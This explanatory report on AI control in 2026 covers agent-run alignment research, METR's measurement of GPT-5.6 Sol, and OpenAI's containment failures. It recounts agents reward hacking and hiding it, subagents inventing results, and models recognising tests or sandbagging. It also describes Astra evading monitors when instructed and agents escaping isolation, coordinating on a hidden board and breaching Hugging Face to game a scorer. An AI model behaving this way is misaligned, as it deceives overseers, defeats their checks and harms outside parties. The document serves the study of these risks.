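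Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to what a developer would need during a pause. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap in Petri. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, closes 72%. This is encouraging for using one model to align a stronger successor. But the comparison favours Sonnet 5, because it worked directly to improve the Petri score, while Anthropic's full training has to deal with many problems besides these ten.

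### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test agents on research that has no score to improve. In their "shadow evaluation", an agent works on the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors review its answer as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

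The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first was whether a language model's persona can be broken down into separate traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's weights. This matters for safety because a model's persona can affect how likely it is to cheat or act without permission. The second was how to build a detector that, without access to the correct answers, warns when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate.

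For each question, an agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional GPU credits, and web access. It could delegate work to other agents and have AI tools review its drafts. Kirgis and colleagues intervened three times. They fixed a software bug, extended the original five-day deadline by 24 hours, and asked the agents to rewrite papers that were too hard to read.

The agents otherwise did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments, and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the study, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. Agents had been much weaker a year earlier. In *EXP-Bench*, a 2025 benchmark of 461 tasks drawn from 51 AI papers, leading agents completed only 0.5% of full experiments.

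### Why the authors rejected the papers

On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas received a 2 and the paper on detectors a 1. Both authors said the writing was hard to follow, but they objected mainly to the research itself.

The detector agent tried a few signals from inside the model, none of which worked, and concluded that no internal signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent also proposed a detector that used only the model's outputs, but Nguyen thought it largely repeated published methods. This detector did much worse on real data than on the artificial data the agent had mostly used.

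David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, thought the agent had picked its five traits without a good reason. The agent also trained the model on text typical of each trait and then measured the trait partly by counting typical words. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words, so this measure could make the agent's control look better than it was. Africa could not see what the method was useful for, since the agent's own results showed it was no better than an existing method when the two were compared fairly.

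The authors found both agents' early hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The detector agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and never returned to a fundamentally different one, although it had about 110 hours left before the original deadline. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

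AI reviewers had warned the agents about many of the same problems. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made the papers more honest but no more interesting. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such reviews might help train better research agents. They also point out that both papers were bad, so the reviews don't show whether the reviewers can recognise bad work or simply reject everything.

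Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, even though the agents were working towards a favourable review. The agents abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them. In five cases a subordinate agent misreported or invented a result, and the agent in charge caught the error each time.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's Codex software. This agent improved on the earlier attempt by using real data in which conditions had changed. But it spent the entire $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for properly testing the solution it chose. Kirgis and colleagues concluded that it, too, made no original contribution.

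### What two cases can show

The experiment shows that agents could do the engineering for two real research projects almost entirely by themselves, but not how often they fail at the rest. Twelve collaborators gave the agents a median 30% chance of producing a paper that the authors would at least weakly accept. An agent with a 30% chance on each question would fail on both about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so two rejections are only weak evidence against that forecast. The agents' behaviour is more informative than the two rejections, because they made similar mistakes in different projects, and largely similar ones with a different model.

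The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they disclose this. These biases could affect the judgment of a borderline paper, but the objections to these papers are specific, and readers can check many of them against the reviews.

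The experiment also had no human comparison. The original authors spent much longer on their papers and used far more computing power for training, so nobody knows how well an expert would have done in six days. The agents had to submit a paper whatever they found, while a human researcher could have decided they had nothing worth publishing yet.

Better elicitation might change the result. Earlier trials with the model's extended reasoning switched off produced much worse papers, and most of the collaborators thought a better setup might help. Kirgis and colleagues also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research. They plan further experiments with more papers and newer models.

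Other studies have used ordinary peer review. Kirgis and colleagues describe how one of three papers by AI Scientist-v2 submitted to a conference workshop in 2025 scored above the acceptance threshold. A paper by another system, Zochi, was accepted at a major language-technology conference that year, with human help in preparing it. These results are hard to interpret because a developer can submit many papers and publicise only the successes. Peer review is also very inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

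### How much useful work people got

The two main experiments differed in more than whether the agents had a score.

| | Alignment failures | Unpublished questions |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reduce a known failure | Answer an open question in a publishable paper |
| Feedback | A score after each attempt | AI reviews of drafts, then an expert review |
| Attempts | About 150 scored methods per failure | One paper per question |
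| Model use | Up to $960 per failure | Roughly $1,000 to $1,250 per paper |
| Main human effort | Choosing and checking the tests beforehand | Setting the question beforehand and reviewing the paper afterwards |

When Chen and colleagues' agents tried a bad idea, it got a low score and they could move on. Each round also began in a fresh session with access to the other agents' results, which may have made it easier to abandon a failing approach. Some of the difference between the studies could therefore come from how the teams organised the agents. Nobody knows how well Kirgis and colleagues' agents would have done with 150 attempts at each question, and someone would have had to judge 150 papers per question to find out.

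If an expert needs two days to review each paper and one in ten is good enough to use, experts spend 20 days reviewing for every useful paper. If half are good enough, they spend four days. In their experiment, Chen and colleagues used benchmarks for most of the reviewing, which took almost no human time, so it hardly mattered that most of the methods were not worth using.

Much of the human work in that experiment came earlier. There were 40 to 60 benchmarks, including the hidden ones, and the team manually inspected about 25 questions and 25 model responses for each candidate benchmark. Chen and colleagues do not say how long this took. If each item took three minutes, checking 50 benchmarks would take 125 hours and cost $18,750 at the rate they paid the human researchers. That is about twice the maximum cost of model use for all ten failures, and it excludes the work of building the system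 and writing its rules.

The team's work produced ten training methods that reduce particular failures in small models and still help in somewhat larger ones. A developer would have to adapt these methods and test them for side effects. The benchmarks could be reused on new models until they became too easy, and each reuse would lower the human effort per result.

Kirgis and colleagues' agents produced literature surveys, working code and a few minor findings. One finding was that training a model on the style of misaligned answers, without their harmful content, did not make it misaligned more broadly. Africa thought this was significant because it was unexpected. But after several days of expert review, the papers were worth very little as finished research.

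The agents might have been more useful as assistants. A researcher who checked the work after five hours could have told the persona agent not to drop its other ideas, and then left it to do the engineering. The experiment did not test this arrangement, which would require more human attention during the project but might avoid most of the wasted work.

Research can be slow even when its results can be scored. Chen and colleagues expect some serious failures to appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each test took two days, five agents working in parallel would need 60 days for 150 attempts, compared with the two days the agents had in the experiment. A company with a two-month lead would use all of it on one round of research. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict which experiments are worth running, but people would have to check whether those predictions were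 reliable for new kinds of failure.

Some failures have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet or they are too rare to measure. Agents looking for these failures would have to make the kind of judgement that Kirgis and colleagues' agents made badly, and could produce the convincing but wrong safety assessments that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns about. Nguyen had worked on the problem himself, so he could see that a few failed signals did not prove that no signal exists. If an agent searched a new model for signs of scheming, found none in six attempts and concluded that there were none, it would make the same mistake, and reviewers who had never studied that model might accept its conclusion.

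## GPT-5.6 Sol: how uncertain capability measurements become near the top of the scale

A company that wants to work just below Max-C, the highest capability its safeguards can handle at an acceptable cost, has to estimate both its system's capability and the limit of its safeguards, and leave a margin for error in both. Suppose it estimates, on an invented scale, that its system is at 70 and its safeguards can contain anything up to 85. If each estimate could be wrong by 10 points, the system might really be at 80 and the limit at 75. The company needs a gap of at least 20 points between the estimates, and more if the system will improve before anyone measures it again.

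In June 2026, METR tried to measure what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do and got results that differed by a factor of more than 20, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating.

### How METR derives a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR derives the horizon as follows:

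1. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals to try them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 2 hours and another needs 8, the task counts as 4 hours long.
2. It runs the AI agent on each task six times.
3. It searches the runs for cheating, and human reviewers check the suspicious ones.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve gives a 50% chance.

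The curve has roughly this form, where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

If h is 2 hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task, a 50% chance on a 2-hour task and a 20% chance on an 8-hour task. The horizon describes task difficulty, and agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do.

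To place the curve, METR needs tasks that the agent can do and tasks that it can't. If an agent solves nearly every task that takes people up to 8 hours, its horizon is longer than 2 hours, but it could be 15 hours or 60. In January, METR (2026) tried to extend the range by enlarging its collection from 170 to 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take people 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

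METR (2026) reported in February that models had nearly exhausted the larger collection of tasks. According to Understanding AI, METR's 95% interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

### Three results for one model

In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. For example, Sol sometimes obtained answers it was not supposed to see.

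METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the horizon in two other ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows why this choice matters. A model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluators discard the cheating, and 80% if cheating counts as success. A 40% rate would mean its horizon is shorter than these tasks, while an 80% rate would mean it is longer and the evaluators need even longer tasks to measure it.

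The best way to score runs in which the model cheated depends on what people want to know. A company that wants honest safety research should count them as failures, although this may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting them as successes probably overestimates the model's skill at the tasks, because finding a flaw in a test can be much easier than doing weeks of work. Discarding them removes all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needs. The ability to find flaws in tests also matters for control, but none of the three figures measures it separately.

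METR considers none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI R&D. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that METR's standard treatment puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR's conclusion is reasonable, but an argument from the trend is weakest when a model departs from it, which is also when a company most needs a good measurement.

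### What the uncertainty means in months

These errors are easier to compare with a company's lead when they are expressed in months of progress. The task length that leading models can manage has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate:

months of progress = 4 × log₂(longer horizon / shorter horizon)

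Going from 5 to 40 hours takes three doublings, or 12 months, while going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings, or 18 months. The same calculation for earlier models shows how the uncertainty grew.

| Model | 95% interval | Doublings | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.7 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 2 to 8 hours | 2.0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 2.1 | 8 |
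| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 to 66 hours | 3.7 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating as failure | 5 to 40 hours | 3.0 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating discarded | 13 to 11,400 hours | 9.8 | 39 |

The intervals for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 date from January 2026, before METR corrected a statistical mistake. Even for these models, which METR could measure fairly well with its tasks, the uncertainty was equivalent to seven or eight months of progress.

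The company in the AI 2040 roadmap has a lead of 1 to 12 months. Suppose it somehow knows that its safeguards will fail at a horizon of 40 hours, and its system's horizon is measured at 11.3 hours, with the same interval as Sol's. The system might be seven months of progress below the limit, or already at it. If the company stops advancing the system as a precaution and the 11.3-hour estimate was right, it will spend its lead working with a system seven months weaker than the best one it could have controlled. If it continues and the true figure is close to 40 hours, it will soon lose control.

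The conversion from hours to months depends on the pace of progress. METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At these rates, going from 5 to 40 hours would take 19, 13 or 9 months. Faster progress makes the error look smaller in months, but also leaves the company less time to notice the error and respond.

Using doublings as a unit also assumes that each is an equal step. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes barely differ in difficulty for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling, so the conversion is more reasonable for a model like Sol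 than for models from 2023.

The human completion times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between human testers would shift every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, or almost five months of progress. It would hardly affect the doubling time, which changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

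METR can also compare models more precisely than the intervals suggest. The intervals mostly reflect how much the results might change with a different set of tasks, but METR gives largely the same tasks to every model. If one model solves far more of them than another, it is probably better, even if nobody knows the exact horizon of either. This is enough to track progress or rank competitors, but a company has to know its system's actual level of capability to find Max-C.

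Measurement uncertainty matters less when a system is clearly below the limit. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, gave an interval of 75 to 350 minutes, a range equivalent to about nine months of progress. METR could still call the model a low-risk improvement because it had already judged that models somewhat better than GPT-5 were unlikely to pose risks by automating AI R&D or by spreading outside human control. As models approach dangerous levels, the margin below the limit shrinks and the measurement error grows.

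### Capability and control

A time horizon measures capability, but control also depends on the safeguards and on the access people give the system. Even a perfectly measured time horizon would therefore not show whether people can control the system.

The horizon also applies mainly to the kinds of task that METR tests, which are self-contained and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A 2-hour task in its tests is closer to what a new employee could do in 2 hours than to what someone who knew the project could do in that time.

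OpenAI has published figures for its own research, where much of the work is messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. The rate also varied with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data like these to argue that METR's chart overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can handle by a large and growing margin.

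Naam's argument is a good reason to expect a system to do less research than its time horizon suggests, but a weaker reason to expect it to be less dangerous. A model trying to break into another computer gets quick, clear feedback, as it does on a coding task, because the attempt either works or fails. Dangerous abilities of this kind might improve as fast as benchmark scores while research judgement improves more slowly.

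Newer measurements also suggest that judgement lags behind. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that capabilities had become harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If judgement continues to lag, the range of capability in which AI systems are useful but still controllable will be narrower for hard-to-check research than for coding.

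### Thresholds that developers use

Developers base their safety rules on more than time horizons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for particular dangerous abilities. In the 2025 version, a model has High capability if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open up unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

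GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, explains that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This finding is more directly relevant to control than a time horizon, because a company can ask whether its own systems would withstand such a model. OpenAI treated the result as a reason to strengthen its safeguards and still released Astra, so it evidently did not regard the Critical level as the limit of control.

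A false negative could occur if evaluators gave a model poor tools or too little time, or if the model was sandbagging. The model would appear below Critical, and OpenAI would develop it with weaker security than its rules require. The mistake might go unnoticed until the model did something its test results had seemed to rule out.

The framework also has a Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR did not believe Sol had reached it, but had to make this judgement without a reliable time horizon estimate.

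Anthropic instead measures the pace of progress, and its threshold for dramatic acceleration is a sustained doubling of that pace. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. With a false negative, Anthropic would have passed the threshold while still believing it had time to prepare.

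This may already have happened. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the version that METR read. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold.

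METR's later assessment, which used data up to October, shows how hard it is to tell 1.9 from the threshold of 2. Its main benchmark estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4.

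It also takes time to establish that a faster rate is sustained. Suppose a capability index used to rise 12 points a year. After three months, it will have risen 4.5 points if progress is now 1.5 times as fast, and 6 points if it is twice as fast. One model that happens to suit the benchmarks could account for the difference. The company could wait another nine months for a clearer answer, but if the rate has doubled, the full year will have brought two years of progress at the old rate.

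Anthropic's threshold indicates how quickly a safety margin will disappear. If a company believes it is twelve months of ordinary progress below its limit and capabilities start advancing twice as fast, it has six months left. Like a time horizon, the threshold does not directly show whether safeguards work.

### When a system recognises a test

All these measurements rely on the assumption that a system behaves in tests much as it would elsewhere. This assumption gets weaker as systems learn to recognise tests. METR observed that Sol had considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation it was in.

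Suppose a company tests a model in 1,000 realistic scenarios. The model recognises 950 of them as tests and follows the rules in all of those. In the other 50, it breaks the rules 10% of the time. The company measures a violation rate of 0.5% (5 in 1,000), but the rate in real use could be 10%. Adding more scenarios of the same kind would make the measured rate more precise, but it could still be 20 times too low.

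A system that recognises tests could also hide what it can do, and the company would then overestimate how far the system was below Max-C. Recognising a test does not prove that a system behaves differently in it. A well-meaning model might mention that a scenario looks artificial and then do what it would have done anyway. But evaluators have to rule out deliberate underperformance, and they can't do this from the test score alone.

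Sol cheated and tended to conceal its misbehaviour, but METR found it reassuring that this was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch this, it would probably also catch more serious misalignment. METR would be more worried by a future model with few visible faults, because developers might have trained it to hide them. An ordinary evaluation before release could not determine whether this had happened, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

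METR's argument gives only limited support for OpenAI's monitoring. The faults OpenAI caught show that it can catch faults of that kind, but not how many subtler ones it missed.

### When people can no longer rely on written reasoning

Current models write out much of their reasoning before they act, and evaluators read it to check whether test results are misleading. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

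This check is weaker for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in evaluations and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without being detected. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

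OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra got about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. This may be a real improvement, and OpenAI says it changed Astra's training to achieve one. But a model that was better at hiding its intentions might also get fewer flags, as METR had warned two months before Astra's release. Astra can evade OpenAI's monitors, but the evidence for this comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told it to, and these don't show that it does so on its own initiative.

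Models may do some reasoning without writing it down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that Astra's 50% time horizon is between 8 minutes and 1 hour when it doesn't write out its reasoning, and notes that this would be a large acceleration on earlier models. Tasks of many hours probably still require written reasoning, which monitors can read. As the time horizon without written reasoning grows, a system could plan more of a harmful action before leaving any trace.

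Developers can speed this up through the designs they choose. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly. Safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and extending it until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

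### What a safety case would add

A time horizon, a cybersecurity test and an acceleration estimate each cover part of what a company needs to know. In a safety case, the company has to combine them into a single argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) studies how to apply safety cases to frontier AI and notes that safety-critical industries have long used them.

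Suppose a company wants agents to do safety research on its internal computers for the next three months. A safety case based on control would have to support at least these claims:

- The company knows the most its agents could do if they tried to cause harm, including anything they held back in tests.
- Its safeguards withstand attacks by people or AI systems at least that capable.
- The gap between the two is larger than the combined error in both estimates, plus any improvement in the agents over three months.
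- The company will notice if one of these claims stops being true, and will then withdraw the agents.

METR's results for Sol would not support the claim about the most the agents could do. The company could instead rely on the benchmark scores and the long-term trend, which METR also used to reach its conclusion, but it would have to say so and explain why Sol could not be an exception. Reviewers would then know which assumption to challenge. If they had only a score and a threshold, they might see that the score is below the threshold and overlook how little evidence supports the score.

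Writing the claims down also shows how small doubts add up. If each of the four claims independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 81%. The company could raise that chance by limiting the agents' access, so that the safeguards have less to withstand, or by approving the agents for two weeks instead of three months. Either change would reduce the amount of research done, but the company would not need a more precise time horizon.

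Writing a safety case does not strengthen weak evidence. A company that wants to continue can build a persuasive argument on an assumption nobody can test, and outside reviewers may lack the access to challenge it. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block risk conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR reports that its conclusions did not change as a result of OpenAI's review, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

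A company also has to write its safety case before its staff start using the model for research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models behind much of Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased, and that three of them finished training between July and October 2026. OpenAI applies its governance framework to some internal uses as well as public releases, particularly where a model might get around oversight. If a company waits until release to write a safety case, its staff may already have spent months using the system for research, giving it the insider access that makes a loss of control most dangerous.

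## OpenAI in 2026: a developer's judgement of what it could contain, tested by events

In July 2026, a research model that OpenAI never planned to release escaped its containment. OpenAI was still measuring the model's capabilities when agents running on it broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Over the next few months, OpenAI paused training twice, restarted it twice and held back a new model. Each decision depended on OpenAI's judgement of which systems it could contain.

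### Warnings before the July breach

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it ran the test in an isolated environment but switched off some safeguards to see the model's full ability. In a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says it had tested and validated the isolation beforehand.

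Agents had been getting around OpenAI's restrictions since May. By 26 May, some had reached the internet from training runs without permission and were leaving messages for each other, although they were supposed to work alone. An OpenAI team noticed some of this around the same time. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to an internal service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

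The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. Responders then discovered the break-in, took the service offline and blocked the routes they had found. The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or realise why it mattered that agents were communicating. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

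Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach affected its data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring detected unusual activity on its own network, and a day later investigators connected this with Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its agents' role on 21 July.

METR and Redwood Research then investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their most common reason was to find out how ExploitGym's scorer worked. Within four hours they had found a general way to produce the answers the test asked for, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would reject answers they got by cheating. OpenAI's version of the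 scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The test encouraged this behaviour. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. Agents that could not solve a task rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky alternatives.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response were out of scope. Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* pointed out that the investigators could not run the model mainly responsible, and that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although Sol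 had played a small part in the attack. They also noted that, in one case, an AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The investigation is still good evidence of what the agents did and why, but the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account to judge how well its containment worked.

### The first pause and the restart

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, and four days later found and shut down another version from the same family. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It announced this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and said its largest planned training run was still on hold.

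Before the incident, the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and their main training runs, which it considered the most dangerous work. Its monitors for written reasoning did not cover the ExploitGym tests. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. If the monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

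OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. A company with a fixed supply of computing power would therefore have to run about 17% fewer agents (1 − 100/120), which is a real loss but far too small to make the agents useless for research. OpenAI had failed to apply safeguards that it had enough computing power to run. By its own figures, it had not reached the limit at which safeguards use up most of what a system produces.

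The pause itself was more disruptive. Straight after the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models in research clusters from doing any work that involved running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, and it moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, but many projects were still waiting in mid-August. A company that pauses because its containment has failed may have to switch off its best AI systems, so safety research loses its AI labour too. People planning for a pause usually assume that researchers can keep using those systems while capability stands still.

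Meanwhile, OpenAI was testing GPT-6 Astra, which had no part in the July incident. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity capability in Astra, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. It restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) and declared its safeguards sufficient for release.

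OpenAI gave two main kinds of evidence for this confidence. The first was a retrospective analysis of the July incident, in which the company found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already used lessons from the incident to make the monitors better at recognising that kind of behaviour. The result therefore shows that they would catch a repeat of the incident, but it is much weaker evidence that they would catch something new.

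The second was a test based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which a model could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but Astra's true rate could still be high enough to matter at scale. If a model makes no attempts in 100 independent tests, its true rate could be as high as about 3%, which would mean some 300 attempts in 10,000 similar tasks. Astra might also have recognised that it was in a test.

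OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was less confident about the longer term. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on 6 September, he argued that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He asked for extreme caution and for voluntary slowdowns until laboratories had shared safety standards, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). His view is consistent with the restart nine days earlier, because a company can have good enough safeguards for its next training run but not for the runs it will want a year later. Still, one of the people best placed to judge OpenAI's methods expected capability to outgrow them.

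### The September incident and what followed

On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. These dates imply that OpenAI noticed the problem and stopped the models within about a day. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the company credits its new monitoring with the discovery.

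OpenAI also held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, shortly before its annual developer conference. Exame, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had done worse in safety tests. OpenAI has since said it needed more time to meet its safety criteria. In this case the company acted on test results before a release, whereas the two pauses were responses to damage afterwards.

During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the new containment. The agents escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found and cut its research models off from the internet. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, describes this work and reports finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from the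 company's monitors. OpenAI had trusted the July environment to keep agents in, but by October it claimed only that agents would find it hard to get out unnoticed, which is more believable.

That claim depends on the monitors. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

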